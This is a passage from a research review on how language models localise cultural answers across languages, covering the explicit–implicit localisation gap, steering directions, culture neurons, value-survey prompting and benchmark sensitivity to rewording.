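If someone asks GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answers "orange". If they ask what colour a pumpkin is in Japan, it answers "green", the usual colour there. Japanese people who speak English as a second language often do the reverse, answering "green" in English but "orange" when the question mentions America. GPT-4o can evidently give the local answer, but doesn't when the language is the only clue to where the user lives.

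Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, compared two kinds of prompt to measure this effect. An explicit prompt states the country, for example by opening with "I live in Turkey". An implicit prompt leaves the model to infer the country from the language. They call the difference in accuracy the explicit–implicit localisation gap:

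gap = accuracy(English question + stated country) − accuracy(translated question, no country)

An answer counts as correct if it fits the local culture. If a model chooses the Turkish answer 92% of the time when asked in English with the country stated, and 56% of the time when asked in Turkish without it, the gap is 36 percentage points. In the preprint, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) defined the gap by the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. The final version counts answers instead, so a change in confidence affects the gap only if it changes the model's choice.

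### The questions and the models

The benchmark covers English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, which stand for the United States, Turkey, Russia, France and Bangladesh. It has about 12,000 items in four datasets.

| Dataset | Typical question | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Is my name more likely to be Sergey or Bill? | Pairs of names about equally popular in their own countries |
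| Cities | Do I more likely live in Chicago or Istanbul? | The largest cities of each country |
| o1-distilled | Is the most common alcoholic drink here rakı or whiskey? | Questions that OpenAI's o1-preview wrote from a few examples |
| CulturalBench | What is a common meal for lunch? | An existing benchmark, after GPT-4o removed the country names |

GPT-4o also translated the prompts. Each question has two options, usually one American and one local. Models sometimes choose an option because it comes first, so Veselovsky and colleagues ran every question in both orders and averaged the results. A model that always chose the first option would therefore score 50%.

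The study tested GPT-4o, two sizes of Gemma 2, Aya Expanse 8B and three versions of Llama 3.1. The table gives the gap in percentage points for five of these seven models.

| Model | Bengali | French | Russian | Turkish | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 27 | 34 | 39 | 38 | 35 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 18 | 24 | 16 | 23 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46 | 32 | 47 | 20 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11 | 25 | 9 | 11 | 43 |
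| GPT-4o | 15 | 12 | 10 | 7 | 34 |

The average gap falls from 35 points in the smaller Gemma model to 22 in the larger one, and from 37 to 20 across the two Llama sizes. The largest single gap is 68 points, for Bengali in Aya Expanse, a model built for multilingual use.

These averages include the English column, where the two prompts differ only in the stated country. Without that column, the average for Llama 3.1 70B is 14 points instead of 20. The larger Llama is much better than the smaller one at inferring the country from Russian, but it chooses the American answer less reliably in English. Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that this is because people use English all over the world. If so, the English gap is hardly a failure, because a model has little reason to assume that someone writing in English is American.

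The exact sizes of the gaps are also uncertain. Average accuracies for the same models in an appendix table imply gaps of about 28 and 15 points for the two Gemmas. The two sets of results differ much more for Aya Expanse, at 30 and 7 points. Both sets show smaller gaps in the larger Gemma and Llama models than in the smaller ones.

Refusals probably account for much of GPT-4o's 34-point gap in English, because the formula counts them as wrong answers. Without a stated country, the model declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names, though it declined somewhat less often in languages other than English. Declining to guess a stranger's name seems reasonable, and is a different problem from giving every user an American answer.

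### How much context a model needs

Stating the country is a strong hint, so Veselovsky and colleagues also tried weaker ones. Before the question, they put one local word chosen at random from the names of a dish, a city, a currency and a cultural object. The Turkish words were "baklava", "Istanbul", "lira" and "nazar", a charm against the evil eye.

Adding one word to the prompt reduced the average gap from 35 to 16 points in Gemma 2 9B, from 22 to 11 in Gemma 2 27B, and from 16 to 7 in GPT-4o. Veselovsky and colleagues write that the gap fell dramatically for all models and languages, but in Llama 3.1 70B it stayed at about 9 points in Russian and rose slightly in Bengali, from 11 to 12. Some of the improvement may come from simple word matching. If the prompt begins with "Istanbul" and the options are Chicago and Istanbul, a model can choose correctly without inferring anything about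 the user.

For GPT-4o, stating the user's language, as in "I am currently speaking Turkish", worked almost as well as stating the country. Its accuracy was 88.5% with the language stated, 89.2% with the country stated and 77.6% with neither. The same language hint raised the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B only from 55.5% to 64.5%, compared with 89.8% when the prompt stated the country. Smaller models may have the necessary knowledge but need a more direct cue to use it.

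### A direction toward local answers

To find where in Gemma 2 9B the country affects the answer, Veselovsky and colleagues copied hidden states between runs, as Ravisankar and colleagues did with failed translations. They copied the last token's state from a prompt that stated the country into a run of the same question without the country. They labelled the options A and B in one prompt and 1 and 2 in the other.

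Copying the state at an early layer had little effect. Copying it at a late layer made the model answer with a letter, because the state already contained the other prompt's answer. At roughly layers 23 to 30, copying tended to make the model choose the local option by its number. The number can't have come from the prompt with lettered options, so the copied state must have carried either the relevant culture or the content of the answer. Copying a state from a translated question into the English one had a similar but weaker effect at the same layers, which suggests the language alone gives the model a weaker signal about the culture.

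They then built a steering direction. For each country, they collected questions that the model answered locally when the prompt stated the country and answered the other way when it didn't:

v = average(last-token state with country) − average(last-token state without country)

Steering with this direction at about layers 19 to 28 increased the share of local answers, and subtracting it pushed answers toward the American option. A direction built from English prompts also worked on prompts in the other languages, so the model seems to represent this preference similarly across languages.

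The direction also carried over between topics. A direction built only from questions about names raised the share of correct answers about cities from 46.6% to 89.6%, compared with 100% when the prompt stated the country. On CulturalBench, the same direction raised the score only from 74.2% to 79.8%, with overlapping margins of error. Names and cities are similar tasks, since both require the model to match a proper noun to a country. The o1-distilled questions on food, traditions and laws, where the score rose from 48.4% to 62.4%, are better evidence of a general cultural direction.

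In Turkish, Gemma 2 9B gave local answers to 55.9% of questions without context, 78.3% with steering and 91.9% with the country stated. Steering therefore recovered about 62% of the difference:

(78.3 − 55.9) / (91.9 − 55.9) = 22.4 / 36.0 = 0.62

The table shows how much the same method, again with directions built from names, recovered for each country.

| Country | No context | Steered | Country stated | Difference recovered |
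|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.8% | 74.2% | 89.4% | 43% |
| France | 54.7% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 34% |
| Russia | 53.2% | 80.2% | 87.7% | 78% |
| Turkey | 55.9% | 78.3% | 91.9% | 62% |

The Turkish figure comes from the best of four ways of building the direction. The other three gave 68.0% to 76.3%, which would recover only 34% to 57% of the difference. Veselovsky and colleagues also chose the layer and strength that worked best for each country, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic.

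### Local answers or just un-American ones

A direction that made the model avoid American answers would raise the score on these questions without representing Turkey at all. One of the four directions might do this. For each country, Veselovsky and colleagues averaged the directions for the other four countries and added the average to prompts in that country's language. This raised the Turkish score from 55.9% to 68.0%, although the average used no Turkish examples. They take this as preliminary evidence of a universal direction that moves answers toward the culture of the prompt's language.

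To check the simpler explanation, they wrote questions with five options, one from each culture, so guessing would give 20%. The Turkish score was 28.5% without context, 44.1% with the universal direction, 52.6% with a direction built for Turkish and 84.1% when the prompt stated the country. In French, the French direction raised the score only from 23.3% to 30.8%, compared with 86.0% when the prompt stated the country.

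These results make the simple explanation less likely but don't exclude it. Suppose that steering only removed the American option, and the model divided those answers among the other four in their existing proportions. For the Turkish score to rise from 28.5% to 52.6%, the model would have had to choose the American option about 46% of the time before steering. That is high for one option in five, but possible for a model that tends to give American answers. Counting how often the model chose each wrong option before and after steering would show whether this explanation is correct.

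The sample texts suggest that the directions represent a region more than a country. When Veselovsky and colleagues steered an English request for a local dish toward Turkey, the model gave a recipe for a Syrian red-pepper dip. With the same steering, a request for a traditional dance produced the dabke, which the model attributed to Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. Steering toward Bangladesh produced a classical dance from Tamil Nadu in southern India. All three answers would count as local if the only alternative were American.

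*Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* suggests that culture and language separate partly by depth.

In this 2025 paper's tests, cultural steering worked best in deeper layers, where the cultural direction was nearly at right angles to the one that steers toward English. The two directions were more alike in shallower layers, so changing one was more likely to affect the other.

### What steering and stated countries cost

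Steering also lowered Gemma 2 9B's scores on general tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points from 68.8%, depending on the country. On TruthfulQA, it fell by 8 to 11 points from 65.1%. The TruthfulQA losses were largest in categories such as misinformation, the paranormal and fiction, and close to zero for health.

Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that steering disturbs the model's American assumptions, which matter more for questions about beliefs and stories than for questions about medicine. But some of those categories are very small (misinformation has 12 questions), and steering toward the United States also lowered the TruthfulQA score by 8 points. At least part of the loss therefore probably comes from changing the hidden state at all, whatever the direction, and steering in random directions by the same amount would show how much.

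Stating the country has a different drawback in longer texts, which become slightly more alike. Veselovsky and colleagues gave the models 24 writing prompts, such as a story about a boy and his kite, and collected 30 responses to each. They turned every response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated the cosine similarity between responses to the same prompt. With the country stated, the average similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 in Gemma 2 9B and from 0.317 to 0.324 in GPT-4o.

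GPT-4o, used as a judge, also rated the texts as more stereotyped when the prompt stated the country. This is partly to be expected, because a text without local references can't contain local stereotypes. Many of the prompts have nothing to do with culture, such as one asking for a simple explanation of photosynthesis, and adding "I live in Turkey" to them may lead the model to include unnecessary Turkish details.

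The judge rated steered texts as less stereotyped than those from explicit prompts in every language except French, and more faithful to the culture in every language except Turkish. The faithfulness ratings are weak evidence because they depend on GPT-4o's knowledge of each culture. Veselovsky and colleagues acknowledge that people from these countries should evaluate the texts.

### Two changes in one comparison

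For every language except English, the gap is the difference in results between an English prompt that states the country and a translated prompt that doesn't. The prompts differ in both language and context, so a model that is worse at Turkish than English would have a larger gap even if it always identified the user's country correctly.

Suppose a model scores 92% in English with the country stated, 84% in Turkish with the country stated, and 56% in Turkish without it. These numbers are invented, but they show how the gap divides:

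92 − 56 = (92 − 84) + (84 − 56) = 8 + 28

Of the 36-point difference, 28 points come from the missing country and 8 from the change of language, including any faults in GPT-4o's translation. Veselovsky and colleagues tested all four combinations of language and context, so their results can be used to separate the two effects.

The benchmark also links each language to one country. This is reasonable for Japanese, but many Bengali speakers live in India, and a French speaker may live in Senegal or Quebec. For these users, the answer the benchmark marks as correct could be wrong. Veselovsky and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

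All seven models date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers). The gaps are smaller in larger models, which suggests that they may be smaller still in newer models, but no newer models were tested.

### Neurons that support cultural knowledge

The steering results show how to make a model use local knowledge, but not where the model stores it. Other researchers have looked for individual neurons that matter for cultural questions.

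Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, collected texts from six cultures and used the same entropy calculation as Verma and colleagues to find neurons that were active mainly on one culture's texts. They then excluded the neurons that were also specific to a language, which they had identified from Wikipedia articles. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained, mostly in the upper layers of the multilingual models.

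Namazifard and Galke found that switching off the neurons they had linked to a culture made the model worse at predicting that culture's texts but had little effect on its predictions of other cultures' texts. The neurons therefore matter for predicting these texts, but the texts could differ in genre and vocabulary as well as culture. They didn't test whether the model could still answer questions about the culture.

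Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, did test this. They scored each neuron by its effect on the probability P of the correct answer:

score = n × ∂P/∂n ≈ P − P(with n set to 0)

Here n is the neuron's value and ∂P/∂n is how fast P changes as n changes. If n is 2 and ∂P/∂n is 0.03, the score is 0.06, so switching off the neuron should lower the probability by about 6 percentage points. With this approximation, the researchers don't have to rerun the model for each of its many thousands of neurons.

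The questions came from BLEnD, a benchmark about everyday life in 16 countries. Yamamoto and colleagues subtracted each neuron's score on the same answer options without the question, to exclude neurons that only help with multiple-choice tests. They also used short reading exercises, whose answer was a country mentioned in the text, to exclude neurons that respond to country names. They chose neurons from questions on food, sport and working life, then tested them on other topics, such as family and holidays.

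Switching off 8,087 neurons in Gemma-3-12B, under 1% of the total, lowered accuracy on the new topics from 64.2% to 37.9%, where guessing would give 25%. Switching off the same neurons lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of general common sense, from 79.7% to 75.1%. Switching off an equal number of random neurons lowered accuracy on the new topics only to 63.6%. In Llama-3.1-8B the effect was much less specific to culture, since accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 76.7% to 52.0%.

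Most of these neurons were in the early to middle layers, contrary to what Namazifard and Galke found. Yamamoto and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier study's result in Gemma-3-12B, and the neurons that the earlier method selected had almost no effect on their test scores. They suggest that those neurons respond mainly to characteristic words. The question-answering test is better evidence about knowledge, because a model can become worse at predicting a text's style while retaining the facts in it.

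Some neurons mainly affected answers about one country and related countries. Switching off the neurons for Mexico had the largest effect on questions about Mexico, followed by questions about Spain. Even the highest-scoring general neuron helped on only 29% of questions, which suggests that these neurons store specific pieces of knowledge. The direction found by Veselovsky and colleagues acts at later layers and behaves more like a general preference for local answers. A model could plausibly retrieve facts about several countries first and then favour one country's answer, but no experiment has yet traced both steps in the same model.

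Yamamoto and colleagues found the neurons using BLEnD questions that all name a country, so their results concern the knowledge a model uses when the country is stated. Measuring the same neurons on a Turkish question with and without the country named would show whether the model fails to retrieve the local fact or retrieves it but answers with the American one.

### Steering toward a language at SemEval-2026

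SemEval is an annual competition in which teams run their systems on the same language tasks. One of its 2026 tasks used an extended version of BLEnD. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), a steered version of Qwen2.5-72B. The team computed a steering direction for each language from ordinary sentences in the FLORES collection, subtracting the average hidden state for the other languages from the average for that language. They hoped that steering the model toward a language would also help it use the associated cultural knowledge.

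The DFKI system answered 86.96% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and came 7th of 17 teams. The winner scored 96.78%. Steering contributed little to the DFKI system's score. In later tests, it improved accuracy by at most 1.5 points for individual combinations of language and region and by less than half a point on average, and it made some combinations worse. The language directions did influence the answers, since random directions had almost no effect.

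Steering is likely to bring smaller gains here than in the experiments by Veselovsky and colleagues, because it could add little information that wasn't already in the prompt. The questions were in English and named the country, as in one about which sport men in Ireland most like to watch, and the official prompt named the region again.

A language direction is also a poor substitute for a cultural one. Mexico, Ecuador and Spain shared one Spanish direction, which can't help a model tell them apart. Where FLORES had no suitable variety, Al Ghussin and colleagues used another, so they gave Singapore Chinese the direction for Malay. Veselovsky and colleagues built directions by subtracting English prompts from their translations. In Turkish, these raised the score from 55.9% to only 65.4%, while a direction built from English prompts with and without the country raised it to 76.3%.

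Newer methods try to capture culture more directly. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) takes the SAE features typical of one culture, subtracts their average strengths in other cultures, and turns the result into a direction. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) builds directions for values from dilemmas that don't mention a country. The benchmark in *YaPO* (2026) includes cultures that share a language, so a system can't succeed by recognising the language alone.

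### Knowledge a model has and answers a user gets

Veselovsky and colleagues argue that explicit prompts measure a model's capabilities, while implicit prompts are closer to what ordinary users write. Many cultural benchmarks, including BLEnD, state the country. The DFKI system's 87% is therefore evidence that the model can usually identify the right answer when the country is named. A user in Turkey who asks in Turkish without naming the country could get noticeably worse answers.

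High accuracy on explicit prompts can also overstate a model's knowledge, especially when there are only two options. Adding "I live in Turkey" makes the choice between Chicago and Istanbul trivial, and Gemma 2 9B got every such question right. An open question about daily life in Turkey would be a harder test of the same knowledge.

Tests with implicit prompts may underestimate how well models do in ordinary use. Questions about the user's name or city make up 60% of the benchmark, but few people ask a chatbot to guess either. Real prompts often mention a local price, dish or place, and the single-word experiment suggests that such details would reduce the gap considerably. Some chat services also give the model the user's location or earlier conversations. Testing real prompts in each language, with their incidental details left in, would better estimate what users get.

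If a model answers a cultural question wrongly even when the prompt states the country, it probably lacks the knowledge, and its developers would need to train it on more local text. If it fails only when the country is missing, a short note about the user's location might be enough. Evaluators can distinguish these cases by asking each question in the local language both with and without the country, then reporting the two scores separately. If people in several countries speak the language, evaluators should also accept a response to the version without a country when the model states which country it is assuming.

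## Opinion and value questions under different languages and wordings

The cultural questions in the previous section had an answer that fitted each country, such as the usual colour of a pumpkin in Japan, but an opinion question such as "How important is religion in your life?" does not. If a model calls religion very important in Arabic and unimportant in Chinese, it may have adapted to the culture of its likely users or reacted to some detail of the translation.

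Even in well-established surveys, translations of the same question can differ in meaning. The World Values Survey, which has run in many countries since 1981, includes a question on whether casual sex is justifiable. The German version refers to frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic version refers to sex outside marriage. A model could therefore give different ratings in German and Arabic while applying the same values.

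### Survey questions in eleven languages

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked ten models survey questions in *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2026). Their 2025 preprint of the same title gives the detailed results. They took 39 questions from the World Values Survey and 24 from Hofstede's Values Survey Module, which compares national cultures on six dimensions, such as individualism. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 70B. They asked the questions in 11 languages, each representing one country, such as Hindi for India and Farsi for Iran. Where no official translation existed, native speakers corrected a machine translation.

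The researchers asked every question in four ways:

- in the local language, with no further instruction
- in the local language, "from the perspective of a human"
- in the local language, from the perspective of, say, a Turkish person
- in English, from the perspective of a Turkish person

The researchers ran each prompt 12 times, producing 332,640 responses. They excluded prompts with no further instruction from most of the analysis, because models sometimes answered these as a person and sometimes as an AI. For example, GPT-4 called leisure time very important in some runs, but in others called it not at all important on the grounds that an AI doesn't need any. The researchers therefore measured the effect of language alone using the prompts that asked for a human perspective.

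Changing only the language altered the answers about as much as naming a nationality in English did. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across countries divided by the mean. On the World Values Survey questions, it averaged 0.16 for language alone, 0.18 for nationality in English and 0.20 for both together, compared with 0.21 for human respondents. Randomness between runs probably explains little of this variation, because repeated runs of one prompt had a coefficient of about 0.10, which averaging 12 runs would reduce to roughly 0.03.

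### Whether the answers moved toward the right country

The table gives two kinds of correlation with human data, because the amount of variation alone doesn't show whether it resembles the differences between people. The first two columns of numbers show whether countries where people score high on a question or dimension also get high scores from the models. The last column shows whether a model gives high and low answers to the same questions, out of 23, as people in the target country do.

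| Prompt | Across countries, Hofstede dimensions | Across countries, World Values Survey | Across questions, target country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local language, human perspective | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Local language, named nationality | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| English, named nationality | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Changing only the prompt language gave the weakest match with human data on all three measures. Stating the country helped more, as with the explicit–implicit localisation gap. Also using the local language brought no consistent further gain, and it worsened the match for differences between countries.

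The prompt language also had a smaller effect than the 0.47 in the last column suggests. Answers to prompts aimed at other countries already matched the target country fairly well, and switching to the target country's language raised the correlation by only 0.08 on average. Naming the nationality raised it by 0.16, in either language. Answers to Russian prompts matched Russian respondents less well than answers to prompts in the other languages did.

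Most of the agreement came from four countries. With language alone, the correlations were 0.74 to 0.84 for Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States, but only 0.23 to 0.38 for the other seven countries. When the researchers asked in English for an Indian perspective, the correlation was 0.20 with Indian respondents' answers and 0.72 with American respondents' answers.

Religion was one of the topics where changing only the prompt language best reproduced the differences between countries. On a scale from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important), the models averaged 1.89 in Arabic and 3.43 in Chinese, while people averaged 1.03 in Egypt and 3.25 in China. DeepSeek-V3 instead rated religion as less important in Arabic (3.50) than in Chinese (3.00).

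Errors can also be large when the correlation is high, because correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the answers. Asked how justifiable homosexuality is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), the models averaged 7.87 for Turkey across the three kinds of prompt, while Turkish respondents averaged 2.08. The models still rated it lower for Turkey than for the Netherlands, as respondents did, which raises the correlation despite the error.

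Explicit framing can produce stereotypes too. When Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked Llama to answer as a Russian, several answers began with "Comrade". An answer that shifts towards a country's views may therefore reflect a stereotype of the country rather than knowledge of what people there think.

All ten models are fairly old, but newer ones have similar problems. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models on 101 questions derived from the World Values Survey. Mentioning a country often changed the answers substantially, but did not always bring them closer to those of people who live there.

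The main weakness of the study by Rigouts Terryn and Bulté is that each question had only one wording per language. The 12 runs show how much a model's answers vary on identical text, but not how much they would vary if another translator had written the question.

### Slovak prompts for a task with known answers

If a task has right answers, researchers can check whether changing the prompt language improves the results or only alters them. Harvan, Šuppa and colleagues did this in *The Brittle Compass* (2026), work first published at a 2025 workshop. They used Slovak news about migration that human annotators had already labelled. The models had to label texts rather than give opinions. They decided whether an article was about migration and whether a sentence concerned Slovakia, and extracted the places that migrants left and reached.

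The researchers compared English and Slovak instructions using the F1 score, which is 1 when a model finds every correct item and adds no wrong ones.

| Task | English prompt | Slovak prompt | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the article about migration? | 0.499 | 0.478 | −0.021 (−0.058 to 0.015) |
| Does the sentence concern Slovakia? | 0.962 | 0.967 | +0.005 (−0.006 to 0.015) |
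| Extract the places | 0.792 | 0.810 | +0.017 (0.003 to 0.033) |

Only the last difference is statistically significant, and Harvan and colleagues did not correct for testing three tasks, so their claim of a consistent pattern in which Slovak prompts often do better is too strong. Individual comparisons showed much larger differences than the averages. Without examples in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on extracting places rose from 0.771 to 0.886 when the instructions were in Slovak, while a DeepSeek model's score on identifying articles about migration fell from 0.536 to 0.294. They ran each combination only once, so some of these differences may be random.

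Removing parts of the prompt had a much larger effect. Removing both the task description and the examples lowered the scores of five OpenAI models by 49% to 77%. Removing only the task description lowered the scores of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o by about 1%, but that of GPT-4o-mini by 24%. Removing only the examples did little harm, and the score of the smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, rose from 0.731 to 0.860.

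The largest drops are weak evidence of sensitivity to wording, because a model can be expected to do badly when nothing in the prompt explains the task. The loss in GPT-4o-mini is more informative, because the task was still clear from the examples in its prompt. A change of the same size on value questions would be harder to interpret, since there would be no correct labels for judging whether the model had become worse.

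### Answer formats and question design

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, made much smaller changes to value questions, reversing the order of the answer options or asking for the text of the chosen option instead of its number. They gave five models 180 four-option questions that people in 15 countries had also answered.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, about a third of the distance between neighbouring options. The format changes often had a larger effect. Khan and colleagues conclude that superficial changes often matter more than real differences between cultures.

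One standard deviation is a rather low threshold for that conclusion, because the most different countries are much further apart. But the measure probably understates the format effects. It multiplies each format's average by that format's share of the answers before subtracting, so with equal shares the result is only half the ordinary difference.

In the same study, models also rated job applications that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating had an effect of 0.770 on preferences between long-term and short-term orientation, but only 0.015 on preferences about power distance, the acceptance of unequal power. Using four, five or six answer options had effects of 0.031 to 0.088, but these were calculated with a different formula and are hard to compare with the others. Sensitivity therefore depends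 heavily on the topic and on the type of change. Asking for reasons also changes more than the format, because it lets the model work through the question.

The answer options can determine whether a model appears to have a preference. Earlier research using forced-choice questions had reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues found unequal values when they offered four options without a neutral one. When they added "No preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. The forced choices alone therefore can't establish a stable ranking of nationalities. The model may still be biased, because it may have learned to give a neutral answer whenever one is available.

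The wording of instructions to represent a country also mattered. With one published prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as human answers from different countries were from each other. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this to 1.94. Khan and colleagues treat both results as failures. That seems harsher than the moderate correlations found by Rigouts Terryn and Bulté would suggest, partly because distance, unlike correlation, counts errors in the overall level of the answers.

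### When reversing the scale matters more than language

Suppose a researcher asks a model in Danish and Korean how important tradition is. The usual list of options runs from "very important" to "not at all important", and the reversed list runs the other way. The researcher recodes the answers so that 4 always means "very important". These averages are invented:

| Prompt language | Usual order | Reversed order | Average of both |
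|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Korean | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

With the options in their usual order, tradition scores 0.4 points higher in Korean than in Danish. Reversing the options raises the Danish score by 0.8, twice the apparent effect of language, and puts Danish 0.6 points ahead. The difference nearly disappears when the scores are averaged over both orders. The researcher should not report a national difference in respect for tradition, because its direction depends on an arbitrary choice of format.

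A large format effect doesn't distort a comparison between languages if it is the same in both. If reversing the options had raised both scores by 0.8 points, Korean would still have been 0.4 points ahead in either order. To check this, the researcher has to test both orders in both languages. Khan and colleagues showed that format effects can be large, but they did not vary the language, so their results don't show whether the effects would cancel in a comparison between languages.

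Even a stable difference would describe only the model's answers in Danish and Korean. Relating it to the views of people in the two countries would require survey data from those countries.

### The comparison with human surveys

People's answers also depend on how survey questions are asked. Khan and colleagues took several of their changes from research on people, whose ratings can depend on the number of options or whether they have to justify their choice. Bilingual people may answer differently depending on the language of the interview, perhaps because they think of different norms in each language. Requiring a model to give identical answers in every language and format would therefore hold it to a stricter standard than researchers apply to people.

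Some variation in answers between languages may be desirable. A user who asks in Arabic how a family should divide an inheritance may want advice that takes local norms into account. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté take no position on whether answers should vary with language, because variation could improve the fit with local values but makes a model less consistent. They conclude that current models achieve neither aim well.

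This is a good reply to anyone who treats every change as a fault, but not every change is cultural. A person who prefers whichever option comes first on a list isn't expressing a national value, which is why survey researchers often randomise the order. The analogy is also imperfect because the model has no nationality apart from what the prompt suggests, while a respondent from Turkey remains Turkish however badly the interviewer words the question.

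### Telling adaptation from noise

If a model has adapted to a culture, its answers should stay fairly stable when researchers reword a question within one language, and should move toward survey data from the relevant population when the language changes. Researchers need evidence of both, because a model can be consistently wrong about a country, and a random shift on a single question has about an even chance of going in the right direction.

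The religion question shows how the two tests would work together. The models' averages in Arabic and Chinese were 1.54 points apart, and the human averages for Egypt and China were 2.22 points apart in the same direction. If, within each language, several good wordings gave averages within 0.2 points of each other, adaptation would be a convincing explanation. If rewording the Arabic question could move the average by 1.5 points, the difference between the languages would be little evidence of adaptation. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté compared the models' answers with human data but didn't test rewordings.

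Evidence on stability within a language is mixed. In *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024) varied the order of the questions and found relatively consistent values within one language, but different values in English and Chinese. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté cite Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), who found that larger models were fairly consistent across rewordings and translations, though less so on controversial topics. These results suggest that the instability Khan and colleagues found is not universal. But many value questions are controversial, and a model that answers consistently when questions are reordered may still change its answers when they are reworded. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), an early study, found a bias toward English-speaking and Protestant European countries, but acknowledges that its results may depend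 on its English prompts and their phrasing.

Researchers should also choose the relevant population before they see the results. Answers in Portuguese could be compared with those of people in Brazil or Portugal, and choosing whichever fits better would exaggerate the adaptation. The model's answers should then move closer to the chosen population's than to those of other populations. This did not happen with the Indian prompts in the study by Rigouts Terryn and Bulté.

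Comparing a model's average answer with a population's is not always enough. If half of a population answers 1 and half answers 10, a model that always answers 5 or 6 can match the average of 5.5 without giving an answer that anyone in the population gave. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, therefore compare the whole distribution of a model's answers with survey data, using prompts in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Comparing distributions is particularly important for models that tend to give neutral answers.

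These studies all measure only answers, so they don't show which internal features caused a change. If a model answers a question about religion differently in Arabic, the cause could be something like the cultural direction that Veselovsky and colleagues found, features that respond to the wording, or a tendency to choose options listed early. Researchers could test this by steering a model along the cultural direction while reversing the order of the options. If steering changed the answers about religion but not the effect of option order, the two effects would probably have different causes inside the model.

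## Benchmark scores after rewording, retranslation and localisation

Unlike opinion questions, tests of knowledge and mathematics have an answer key. If a model's score on such a test falls when researchers reword it, translate it again or adapt it to another country, the model may handle the new version less well, but the new version or its scoring may also be faulty.

### Rewording English questions

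Sclar and colleagues found that superficial formatting choices could change a score by up to 76 points (*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, 2023, cited in Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, 2026). That is an extreme case, and it concerns the layout of the prompt more than the wording of the questions.

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) took about 53,000 questions from six English multiple-choice benchmarks and had GPT-4o mini write five rewordings of each. They then ran 34 models on the original and reworded questions, keeping the answer options and their order the same.

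On average, the models gave the same answer to all six versions of 70% to 85% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. This average overstates their stability. Six of the 34 models had almost identical scores on every benchmark, always between 22% and 27%, as would happen if each chose the same option number every time. A model that did this would be perfectly consistent, but its accuracy would nearly always be at chance. This probably also explains the negative correlation (−0.51) between accuracy and consistency among models of up to 15 billion parameters, which Lunardi and colleagues leave partly unexplained. Among larger models the correlation was positive (0.79).

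Most models did worse on the rewordings. Lunardi and colleagues tested this with 1,000 random mixtures of the six versions, choosing a version separately for each question. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original wording than on the mixtures, five scored about the same and one scored lower.

That count is a poor measure of the size of the decline. With about 14,000 questions, the random choices largely cancel out, so the mixtures' scores should differ by only a few tenths of a point, and a model that lost half a point could count as having declined. Average accuracy across all models is more informative. It was 54% on both the first and the last rewording, while the paper's benchmark averages imply about 59% for the original wording. The two figures may not cover exactly the same questions, but a decline of that size would fit the changes of 5 points or less that Faghih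 and colleagues found.

Some of the decline may come from flawed rewordings, which Lunardi and colleagues had not yet checked by hand. Their main evidence of quality was that adding more rewordings produced more distinct answers, but rewordings that changed a question's meaning would do that too. Their prompt also told GPT-4o mini to complete sentence fragments naturally. This could spoil questions in HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, where the model has to choose how an unfinished passage continues.

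Another possibility is that the models had seen the original wordings during training. Lunardi and colleagues suggest this because the decline affected more models on older benchmarks. However, the correlation was not significant and came from only six benchmarks.

The models' ranking changed little. Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of models, was above 0.9 on each benchmark. At 0.9, about 5% of pairs swap places, or 28 of the 561 pairs among 34 models. But these models' average scores ranged from 24% to 87%, so most pairs were too far apart for a few points to reverse their order. Wording can change the order of models with similar scores. Janeiro and colleagues cite *Brittlebench* (2026), in which changes that preserved the meaning lowered leading models' scores by up to 12% and reversed rankings in most comparisons.

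### Scoring rules that miss correct answers

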